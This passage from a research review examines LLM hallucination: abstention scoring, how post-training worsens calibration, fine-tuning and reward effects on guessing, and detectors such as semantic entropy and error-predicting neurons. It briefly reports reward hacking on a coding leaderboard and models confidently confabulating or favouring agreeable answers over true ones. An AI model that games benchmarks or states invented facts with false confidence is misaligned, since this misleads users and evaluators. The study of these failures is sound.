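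Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also asked models how confident they were. The models' abstention rates and stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. The researchers then applied the threshold formula to the stated confidence and withheld every answer that fell below the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5 mini's score from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. Abstaining on every question would have scored higher, at zero, but the improvement shows that the model's stated confidence contained information that its decisions about whether to answer didn't reflect.

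Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the wording that Kalai and colleagues had used in their experiment. The main test covered 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points, although the rule calls for it to rise with the threshold.

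In another test, Moon told the model the probability that its own answer was right, so the model only had to compare that number with the threshold. The threshold still made little difference to how often it abstained. Eight other models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also barely changed how often they abstained when the threshold rose.

A model that abstains often under an open rubric may therefore be reacting to the mention of abstaining rather than to the stakes. The larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, so the problem may depend partly on a model's size or training. Supporters of open rubrics can also reply that a test that models fail is useful because it shows developers what to improve. But the hope that one model could do best at every stated penalty has not yet been met. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on a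 range of stated penalties, it responded in the right direction but only weakly, and it did worse than a set of models each trained for one penalty.

### Users who state no rubric

People who ask a chatbot about an abbreviation don't include a scoring rule, such as one that deducts three points for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues accept that questions without such a rule are closer to real use. A model could learn to abstain when the prompt includes a scoring rule and keep guessing when it doesn't.

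The user doesn't have to state the stakes. A company that builds a medical assistant could put a threshold in the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. For other uses, Kalai and colleagues suggest asking plain questions with a hidden penalty suited to the context, to test whether a model can judge how serious an error would be. They admit that graders would struggle to put numbers on different harms. Their experiment doesn't show whether practice with stated thresholds would make a model more careful when nobody states one.

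### Tests that already penalize errors

Deducting marks for wrong answers is an old idea. Kalai and colleagues mention Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Some tests for language models do the same. AA-Omniscience deducts points for errors, and Anthropic has reported a "net score" that gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Models still confabulate even though such tests exist, so it might seem that scoring is not the problem.

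Kalai and colleagues reply that a few specialised tests can't outweigh the many that reward guessing, so they want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks and not just add new ones. They cite Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction". Their claim is hard to test for now, because they predict a large improvement only after most of the influential leaderboards have changed.

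Leaderboards sometimes change their rules. Naboulsi notes that in August 2026, for part of its coding index, the testing company Artificial Analysis began giving zero to attempts it judged to be reward hacking, such as copying a solution from the web. That change penalizes cheating but doesn't reward a model for admitting it doesn't know.

### Whether better incentives would be enough

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, offer a rival explanation of why hallucinations persist. They conjecture that models can't distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones well enough to abstain without withholding a good deal of correct information. In their simulation, a model with good confidence calibration gets 25% of its answers wrong. To bring that down to 5%, it has to withhold 52% of its right answers. Developers are often unwilling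 to give up that many right answers, and a developer who cares about usefulness might refuse even without leaderboards.

The two explanations are compatible. A penalty for errors can make it worthwhile for a model to withhold some right answers to avoid giving wrong ones, but it can't reduce the number of right answers the model has to withhold. That number depends on how well the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If it can do this well, as GPT-5 mini's abstentions on SimpleQA suggest to some extent, changing the incentives could remove many errors while losing relatively few right answers. If it can't, the same change would make the model more honest but much less useful.

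Yona and colleagues would rather have models hedge doubtful answers suitably than withhold them. Kalai and colleagues agree that sorting responses into right, wrong and abstained is a simplification, and that tests should eventually account for phrases such as "I would guess". Binary grading gives models no reason to hedge either, because a right answer earns the same point with or without a hedge.

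## What fine-tuning does to calibration and to guessing

Base models are often good at estimating their own chance of being right, but post-training usually makes them worse at it. The best-known evidence is from 2023.

### From GPT-4 to newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It measured confidence as the probability the model gave each of the letters A to D. The base model's confidence closely matched how often each option was right. After post-training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback, the match was much worse. Both versions scored equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so the model hadn't lost knowledge.

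Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison on MMLU with six newer open-weight models. They used the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts a model's N probabilities into ten groups and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size n:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − confidence|

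They also separated two changes that usually come together. Post-training alters the model's parameters, and it introduces a chat format, which divides the text into messages from the user and the assistant. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points.

| | Base model | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
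| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| Average | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, while the calibration error more than tripled. Most of that increase in error came from the training itself. The chat format added a little, possibly because it presents answers as the model's own. In another test, the researchers showed each model an answer, either as its own earlier message or as the user's, and asked how likely it was to be right. On average, the models were 16 to 27 points more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked.

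Multiple-choice tests are a poor measure of how a chatbot behaves when it writes its own answers, so *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used free-form questions and took the average probability of an answer's tokens as the model's confidence. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, post-trained versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Olmo2 had calibration errors of 17 to 34 points. Using the matching base models' probabilities for the same answers reduced the errors to between 3 and 11 points. It also reduced the errors on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, but only to between 23 and 32 points.

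There are other exceptions to the rule that base models are well calibrated. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model got only 33% of its answers right on a test of causal reasoning, despite giving most of them more than 95% confidence. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that for all five Qwen3 models it tested, the base model's probabilities were a worse guide than checking whether the post-trained model gave the same answer repeatedly.

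### Why pretraining produces calibration

The probability of an exact wording is a poor measure of a model's confidence in a fact, because the model can express the same answer as "Paris" or "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics with models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion parameters, but many post-trained models were overconfident.

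They explain the base models' calibration with an argument like the earlier one about distributional calibration. Suppose that on some group of questions a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, which is right only 60% of the time. The average cross-entropy loss from choosing between that answer and all others is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696

If the model lowered its confidence to 60%, the loss would fall to about 0.673. Pretraining should find such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. We can be less sure that pretraining finds all these adjustments. To make one, a model has to change the probability of its first word according to how likely an answer beginning with that word is to end up at "Paris", so it has to estimate in advance what it will answer.

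That condition explains why base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics before answering. On school-level problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but it often had only a small lead over the others. A model that works out its answer as it goes can't predict the answer from the question alone, so the argument for calibration no longer applies.

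The theory also doesn't cover training that uses a different objective. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers with the same loss as pretraining were fairly well calibrated. A third version, which was also trained on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation), was badly miscalibrated. However, Tan and colleagues found that every stage of post-training hurt calibration in Olmo2 models. The two studies measure confidence differently, so it isn't clear whether fine-tuning on examples harms calibration by itself.

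### Two claims about calibration that seem to conflict

These studies treat the loss of calibration as a concern. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers damage calibration because they optimise accuracy and don't measure calibration. But Kalai and colleagues write that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated."

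They mean distributional calibration, a match with the source of the training data, while the other studies mean confidence calibration, a match with accuracy. The earlier example of 1,000 birthdays shows the difference. The source mentions everyone equally often and always gives a date, and the model has learned 800 of the dates. A user asks for all 1,000, and after each reply the model reports how likely a date is to be right. It reports 100% for the 800 it knows. The table shows four ways it could handle the other 200.

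| Reply about the other 200 people | Reported confidence | Wrong answers | Distributional miscalibration (δ) | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A date picked at random | 1 in 365 | about 199 | 0 | 0 |
| A date picked at random | 100% | about 199 | 0 | about 20 points |
| One invented date per person, always the same | 100% | about 199 | about 20% | about 20 points |
| "I don't know" | 1 in 365 for any date | 0 | 20% | 0 |

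The first model behaves like an ideal base model and has both kinds of calibration. The model that answers "I don't know" has lost distributional calibration, because the source never produces that answer. Kalai and colleagues consider this loss desirable. The model has kept its confidence calibration, since it still gives any particular date the right probability. The second model has kept distributional calibration but lost confidence calibration, and the third has lost both.

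The first two models make the same number of errors, so losing calibration doesn't by itself create falsehoods, but it does remove a way of avoiding them. If a developer withheld every answer with a reported confidence below 50%, the first model would behave like the last one, while the second would still output made-up birthdays.

The GPT-4 charts appear on both sides of this discussion because they come from a multiple-choice test. On such a test, the probability that the model will generate the letter B is also its confidence in option B, and there is no option to abstain.

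Post-training may leave a confidence estimate inside the model even when its outputs no longer reflect it. Tan and colleagues trained a linear map from the last layer of a post-trained model to that of its base model. With the probabilities they recovered this way, Llama 3.1's calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 17 points to 4. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in base models' activations that tracks confidence, and used it to raise or lower the post-trained versions' stated confidence.

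Researchers have proposed several ways in which training could turn a calibrated base model into a confident guesser.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

The example answers people write for fine-tuning include facts that the base model never learned. Several researchers conjectured that a model trained to repeat such facts would learn to make statements without any basis.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They first asked the base model each question 170 times, using ten sets of worked examples. If it never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on new questions.

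The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it adapted to known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes, the model had memorised them all and its accuracy on the test questions had fallen. A simple formula described the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

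Here k and u are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned to answer, each as a share of the dataset. For a dataset that is half unknown facts, the formula implies that learning all of them lowers accuracy by about 4 points, and measured accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. With a dataset of only unknown facts, accuracy on questions that the base model had always answered correctly fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8%.

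The researchers also replaced the answers to the unknown facts with "I don't know". The table gives their results for the dataset in which half the facts were unknown, converted to shares of all test questions.

| Training answer for unknown facts | Training length | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Stopped early | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| The true answer | 50 passes | 39% | 61% | 0% |
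| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36% | 22% | 41% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34% | 21% | 44% |

With early stopping, the new labels removed about 35 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 7 right ones. So the training examples greatly affected how often the model guessed, although the base model's knowledge was the same in every case.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation. A model can't work out the answers to unfamiliar training questions, but it can reduce its loss by learning what kind of answer they usually have. It then gives that kind of answer to any unfamiliar question. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions in which the right answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards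 an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was.

In a similar experiment with trivia questions, one model was trained to answer "I don't know" only to unfamiliar questions. Another was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but these were unrelated to familiarity. The first model abstained more as questions became less familiar, while the second abstained at about the same rate regardless. To teach a model when to abstain, developers therefore have to pair "I don't know" with questions that are unfamiliar to that particular model.

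A later study, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), disputes part of this account. It reproduced the original effect with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. In the smallest model, accuracy on well-known facts that were not in the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

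They then tested whether the model was learning to guess or forgetting old facts because new ones interfered with them. They taught it the countries of invented places. Some had names like "Bergadena", built from pieces of real place names, and others had random codes like "Loc_fcfb46ee". If training on unknown facts teaches a habit of guessing, both kinds of name should do similar harm. With a million new facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points. With random codes, accuracy never fell by more than 4 points. Partly realistic names had an effect in between. Interference could mean, for example, that after learning Bergadena is in Greece, the model might place Milan there too.

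*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that answers learned in fine-tuning become more likely even in irrelevant contexts. Kaplan and colleagues also reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2 with self-distillation, which penalizes the model for moving away from its own earlier predictions. The model still learned nearly all the new facts.

This is good evidence that interference causes the loss of known facts. But Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts the model had known before, whereas Kang and colleagues looked at what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. Fine-tuning could both damage some knowledge through interference and teach a model to guess when a question is unfamiliar.

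### Raters and reward models that prefer confidence

Developers often train chatbots on human judgements of which answer is better, and people may prefer the confident one. According to Imamura's summary of the experiments in *Fool Me, Fool Me* (Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024), many users preferred falsehoods stated confidently or without a warning to an explicit admission that the model didn't know. Imamura also cites Sharma and colleagues (2024), whose work suggests that human preference data sometimes favour agreeable or well-written answers over true ones.

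Such a preference doesn't have to be strong to reward guessing. Suppose that raters always prefer a right answer to "I don't know", and prefer a wrong answer to it 40% of the time. A guess with probability p of being right then wins a share p + 0.4(1 − p) of comparisons with "I don't know". This is more than half whenever p is above 1/6, so a model trained to win comparisons should guess even when the guess is probably wrong.

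Developers usually use people's judgements of some outputs to train a reward model, which then scores outputs automatically during training. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct, and that this makes the chatbot overconfident.

A reward model can also encourage invention because it lacks the facts needed to check claims. Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to write biographies and plot summaries, using reward models meant to add 2 points for each true claim and subtract 3 for each false one. One reward model learned from texts by GPT-3.5, which has more factual knowledge than Llama 2, and overrated unfamiliar claims. Another learned from texts by Llama 2, in which unfamiliar claims were usually false, so it gave such claims low scores.

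| Training method | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Example texts only | 47% | 45% |
| Reward model trained on GPT-3.5's texts | 53% | 54% |
| Reward model trained on Llama 2's own texts | 64% | 80% |

Training with either reward model improved accuracy, but the one that overrated unfamiliar claims left many more false statements in the output. Training with the more cautious one produced shorter, vaguer texts about obscure subjects, with about as many true facts.

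### Rewards for the final answer

Rewarding a reasoning model only for correct final answers can make it overconfident even if it never has the option to abstain. Suppose that, given everything a model has learned, one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. A calibrated model would give the two answers in those proportions and would be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A model that always gave the first answer would be right 60% of the time, so the reward favours always giving it. If a researcher sampled 50 answers from that model, all 50 would be the same, which would suggest 100% confidence in an answer that has a 40% chance of being wrong.

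When a model may abstain, the result of fine-tuning depends on the reward for abstaining. Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions and two more on trivia.

| Right | Wrong | Abstained | Behavior on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −3 | −3 | Guessed |
| +2 | −3 | 0 | Abstained |

The first reward is equivalent to binary grading, because adding 3 to each number and dividing by 5 gives 1, 0 and 0. Under the second, answering raises the expected reward only if the chance of being right is above 60%. Both versions still answered familiar questions correctly, so changing one number in the reward determined whether the model guessed when it didn't know. This result on factual questions agrees with the experiment on logic puzzles by Mohamadi and colleagues.

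These models trained on the same kind of question that the researchers later tested, so the experiments don't show whether a model rewarded for solving mathematics problems also becomes more willing to invent a birthday. Reasoning can also remove errors, as DeepSeek-R1's letter counting showed. But when Kalai and colleagues asked R1 for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, it answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" and said it was from Harvard in 2005. The title and year were wrong. This is a single example, but it fits the statistical argument about arbitrary facts.

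### Falsehoods that post-training removes

Post-training has also made models more truthful in many ways. In the GPT-4 report that showed the loss of calibration, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a test that pairs facts with popular falsehoods, but it did much better after post-training. For example, the post-trained model rejected the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. OpenAI notes that it didn't check whether the post-training data included questions from the test. GPT-4 also scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal factuality tests, though that comparison doesn't separate the effect of post-training from that of better pretraining.

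Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that several post-training methods reduce hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Fine-tuning can also help a model use what it already knows. When Gekhman and colleagues trained a model only on facts that the base model sometimes got right, it scored 70% on other facts of that kind, compared with 60% after training on facts it always got right. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on ordinary instructions and tested it on facts that weren't in them. Standard training lowered accuracy from 82% to just under 80%, but self-distillation raised it to 85%.

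Post-training can reduce misconceptions, but it sharply increased fabricated citations in Naboulsi's tests. This may be because misconceptions are common in the training data and raters can often recognise them, while an invented reference looks like a real one, so a rater has to look it up.

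## Whether models can tell what they do not know

A model can answer "I don't know" instead of confabulating only if it has some usable sign that its answer would be wrong. If that sign is reliable, most confabulations are avoidable, which supports the view that training and scoring cause them. If it is unreliable, a model that abstains to avoid confabulating will also withhold many right answers, as Yona and colleagues suspect.

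Researchers usually grade such a signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a signal can have a high AUROC and still be badly calibrated.

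### Asking the model to judge itself

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested two kinds of self-evaluation on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the first, called P(True), the model answers a question, then receives the question again with its own answer and has to choose between "True" and "False". The probability it gives to "True" is its confidence.

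This confidence was reasonably well calibrated when the prompt included a few worked examples, and answers given a confidence above 50% were far more likely to be right than answers in general. Without examples, most confidence scores stayed close to 50%. Judgements of short answers improved when the prompt also included five of the model's own attempts at the same question.

The second kind, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the model's estimate, before it answers, of its chance of being right. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained the model to predict what share would be right. The model estimated an 18% chance that it could correctly say which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the training had included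 no such articles.

A model could do well at predicting which questions it will answer correctly just by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had different pretraining data. Each model predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, so the predictions were based at least partly on something specific to each model.

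They also looked briefly at models after reinforcement learning from human feedback. These models seemed badly calibrated, but flattening their probabilities by one fixed amount largely corrected this on three different tests. Post-training had mostly exaggerated these models' confidence without destroying the information in it.

### Comparing several answers

Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, doesn't ask the model for an opinion. It samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the meanings vary. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which another language model can judge. In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c, and

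semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

The table works this out for four sets of ten invented answers.

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | "Paris" six times, "It's Paris" three times, "The capital is Paris" once | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |
| Target of the drug sotorasib | KRAS G12C six times, KRAS G12D four times | −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 | 0.67 |
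| Birthday of an obscure person | Ten different dates | −10 × 0.1 ln 0.1 | 2.30 |
| A question that invites a popular misconception | The same wrong answer ten times | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |

If we counted each wording separately, the answers about Paris would have an entropy of 0.90, which is higher than the figure for sotorasib. A system that abstained when entropy exceeded 0.5 would correctly withhold the birthday, but it would also withhold an answer about sotorasib that is right six times out of ten, and it would state the misconception.

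Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a simpler relative of P(IK), a classifier that predicts errors from the model's internal state. These tests counted every kind of wrong answer, including consistent ones that the method can't detect, so the 0.790 average understates how well it finds arbitrary errors.

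The method needs no labelled examples and no access to a model's internals. Farquhar and colleagues applied it with GPT-4 to 150 claims from biographies of 21 little-known people, and it detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. The method sometimes fails when grouping answers by meaning. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others, the program treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

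The comparison with P(True) suggests that a model's answers contain more information about the gaps in its knowledge than its self-assessments do. But P(True) improved with model size, so the gap may be smaller in newer models.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the signal inside the network. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into many components, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. They asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

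For all four types of entity, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. In the smaller model, for example, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed these features in the chat version of the smaller model while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities:

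- When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined to answer almost every time. The same change made it decline to answer about a famous basketball player.
- When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer represent this feature, it declined far less often.
- When they strengthened the "known" feature, refusals fell slightly. Asked about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, the model now invented an answer, whereas before it had declined.

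They also found part of the mechanism. Later parts of the network retrieve facts by attending to the name, and the "unknown" feature reduces that attention.

The autoencoders had been trained on the base model, which nobody had taught to decline questions, so fine-tuning seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behavior. This is good evidence that post-training can teach a base model to decline questions when it doesn't know the answer. However, the interventions were very strong, about twice the size of the model's whole internal signal at that point, and the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

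Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, certain features push the model to reply that it doesn't have enough information. When a question concerns a familiar name such as Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress this default and the model answers. When the name is unfamiliar, such as Michael Batkin, the default stays active and the model declines to answer. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model fairly consistently replied that Batkin plays chess.

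The same circuit can misfire without intervention when the model recognises a name but doesn't have the fact the user wants. When asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Features for known names were weakly active, and Claude declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them enough. It had declined without suppression when asked the same question about a less famous researcher. Anthropic cautions that its tools capture only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

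The misfire shows why recognising a name is an imperfect guide to what a model knows. A model may have read a great deal about a person without seeing that person's birthday, so detecting the gap requires a signal about the particular fact. Ferrando and colleagues found a candidate feature in Gemma 2B's chat model. It is active before the answer begins, and it predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the feature responds to statements that something is undisclosed or still under investigation.

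### Neurons that predict errors

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for the signal in individual neurons. They collected 1,000 trivia questions that a model answered correctly in all ten attempts and 1,000 that it got wrong in all ten without abstaining. They measured how much each neuron contributed while the model produced the key words of its answer, then fitted a classifier to predict errors from as few neurons as possible.

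In six models, classifiers using fewer than one neuron in a thousand correctly classified 70–84% of new trivia answers, where chance was 50%, and 66–76% of answers to biomedical questions. Making these neurons more active generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, abandon right answers when a user objected, and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons reflect a general tendency to comply with requests, and that confabulation is one result of this tendency.

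The classifiers from the post-trained models still predicted errors well above chance when applied to all six matching base models. In most of the models, post-training had also changed the neurons less than other neurons. Both results suggest that the neurons arise in pretraining.

Gao and colleagues take this as support for the theory that pretraining makes hallucinations inevitable. The finding fits the statistical account of where the errors start, but it doesn't show that they must persist after post-training. If a neuron predicts a base model's errors, post-training could use that signal to prevent them.

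*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. The retest confirms the prediction but casts doubt on the idea of special neurons. In Gemma, between four and nine neurons out of 348,160 predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.974 on biomedical questions, 0.811 on trivia and 0.628 on real search queries. However, 19 of 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with others that the classifier had left out, and no neuron was selected for all three question sets. The signal seems to be spread over many neurons, with the method picking a few of them more or less arbitrarily.

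Suppressing the selected neurons in Gemma lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The difference was statistically significant but small. One might expect a model without its "hallucination neurons" to make fewer errors, but the grader counted refusals as wrong, so the lower accuracy could reflect more mistakes or more refusals. Cavus and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so the claim about pretraining still rests on the original study.

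Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, describes a way to estimate how uncertainty in a network's weights affects some of its predictions, but nobody has yet shown that the method detects a chatbot's hallucinations.

### What a signal of a given quality costs

An AUROC doesn't directly show how many right answers a system must give up. The table estimates this for three of the results above, assuming that the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width.

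| Signal | AUROC | Right answers lost to stop half of the wrong ones | Right answers lost to stop 90% of the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, search queries (Cavus and colleagues) | 0.628 | 32% | 79% |
| Semantic entropy, average (Farquhar and colleagues) | 0.790 | 13% | 56% |
| Neurons, biomedical questions (Cavus and colleagues) | 0.974 | 0.3% | 7% |

The rows come from different models and questions, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. Cavus and colleagues also dropped every question that the model answered correctly only some of the time, which makes the rest easier to classify. But the table does show that filtering with a signal of 0.79 can remove many confabulations while losing few right answers, and that removing nearly all confabulations would mean losing more than half of the right answers.

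### New subjects and repeated errors

A signal that works on familiar questions may fail on others. When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) only on trivia, it ranked new trivia questions well but did much worse on most other tasks. The table gives the AUROC for their largest model.

| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on every task except school maths |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
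| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |

Calibration also got worse. After training on trivia only, the model gave low estimates for nearly all the story completions, so it would have abstained on many it could get right. Broader training still left out school maths questions. It improved the model's ranking of them but turned its underconfidence on them into overconfidence.

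Later studies found similar failures. The classifier that Farquhar and colleagues used for comparison got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset, which is one reason they prefer a method that needs no training. Gao and colleagues tested their neuron classifiers on questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist. The classifiers identified 97% of cases correctly with Llama 3.3 70B but only 43% with Llama 3.1 8B, where randomly chosen neurons achieved 51%.

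Errors that a model repeats are harder to detect. In a University of Oxford article (2024), Farquhar warns that semantic entropy won't catch consistent mistakes, and adds that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

Models commonly make errors with high certainty even when they know the answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) examined hallucinations on questions whose answers the model knew. In 10% to 40% of these hallucinations, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. *HACK* (2025) reports a range of 9–43% across several models and three measures of certainty. Even if a detector caught these errors, "I don't know" would be a poor remedy, because the model could have given the right answer.

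*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) finds that larger models make far fewer errors that vary between samples, but errors that repeat across samples stay about as frequent or become more common. If this trend continues, comparing samples will miss a growing share of the remaining errors. All four types of detector in the study performed poorly on repeated errors. Detection improved when the researchers added evidence from the internal state of a second model, because different models often repeat different mistakes.

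Limited memory could explain some confident errors, since the optimal store described by Guo and Li gives certain falsehoods the same confidence as facts.

### When automatic detection is impossible

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove a limit on detectors that learn only from true statements. They add a set G, which contains everything that some language model can output, to the game in which an adversary secretly picks a language K from a list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time. The detector can check whether any string belongs to G or to a given candidate. After each revealed string, it guesses whether the model hallucinates, meaning that G contains something outside K. It succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on.

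The theorem states that a detector can succeed for every K on the list and every G exactly when K can be identified in the limit. Gold and Angluin showed that such identification is impossible for many lists.

The sets of integers from the breadth argument show why. The candidate Lₙ contains every integer from −n upwards, and Z contains all the integers. Suppose the model can output any integer, so G is Z. It hallucinates if K is one of the Lₙ, but not if K is Z. As before, the adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on, and adds the next negative number each time the detector reports a hallucination. If the reports eventually stop, K is one of the Lₙ, and the detector then fails to report a real hallucination. If they never stop, K is Z and every report is a false alarm.

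The general proof uses a detector to build an identifier. The identifier treats each candidate language in turn as if it were a model's output, and picks the first one that contains all the revealed strings and that the detector clears. The revealed strings eventually rule out any candidate that lacks part of K, and the detector eventually rules out any that contains strings outside K.

The obstacle disappears if the detector also receives labelled errors. If the adversary must eventually show every possible string, marked as true or false, the detector only has to check whether the model can output any of the strings marked false. If the model hallucinates, one of its falsehoods will eventually appear among them. This method works for every countable list of candidates, and Karbasi and colleagues see the result as a reason to train detectors and models with expert feedback.

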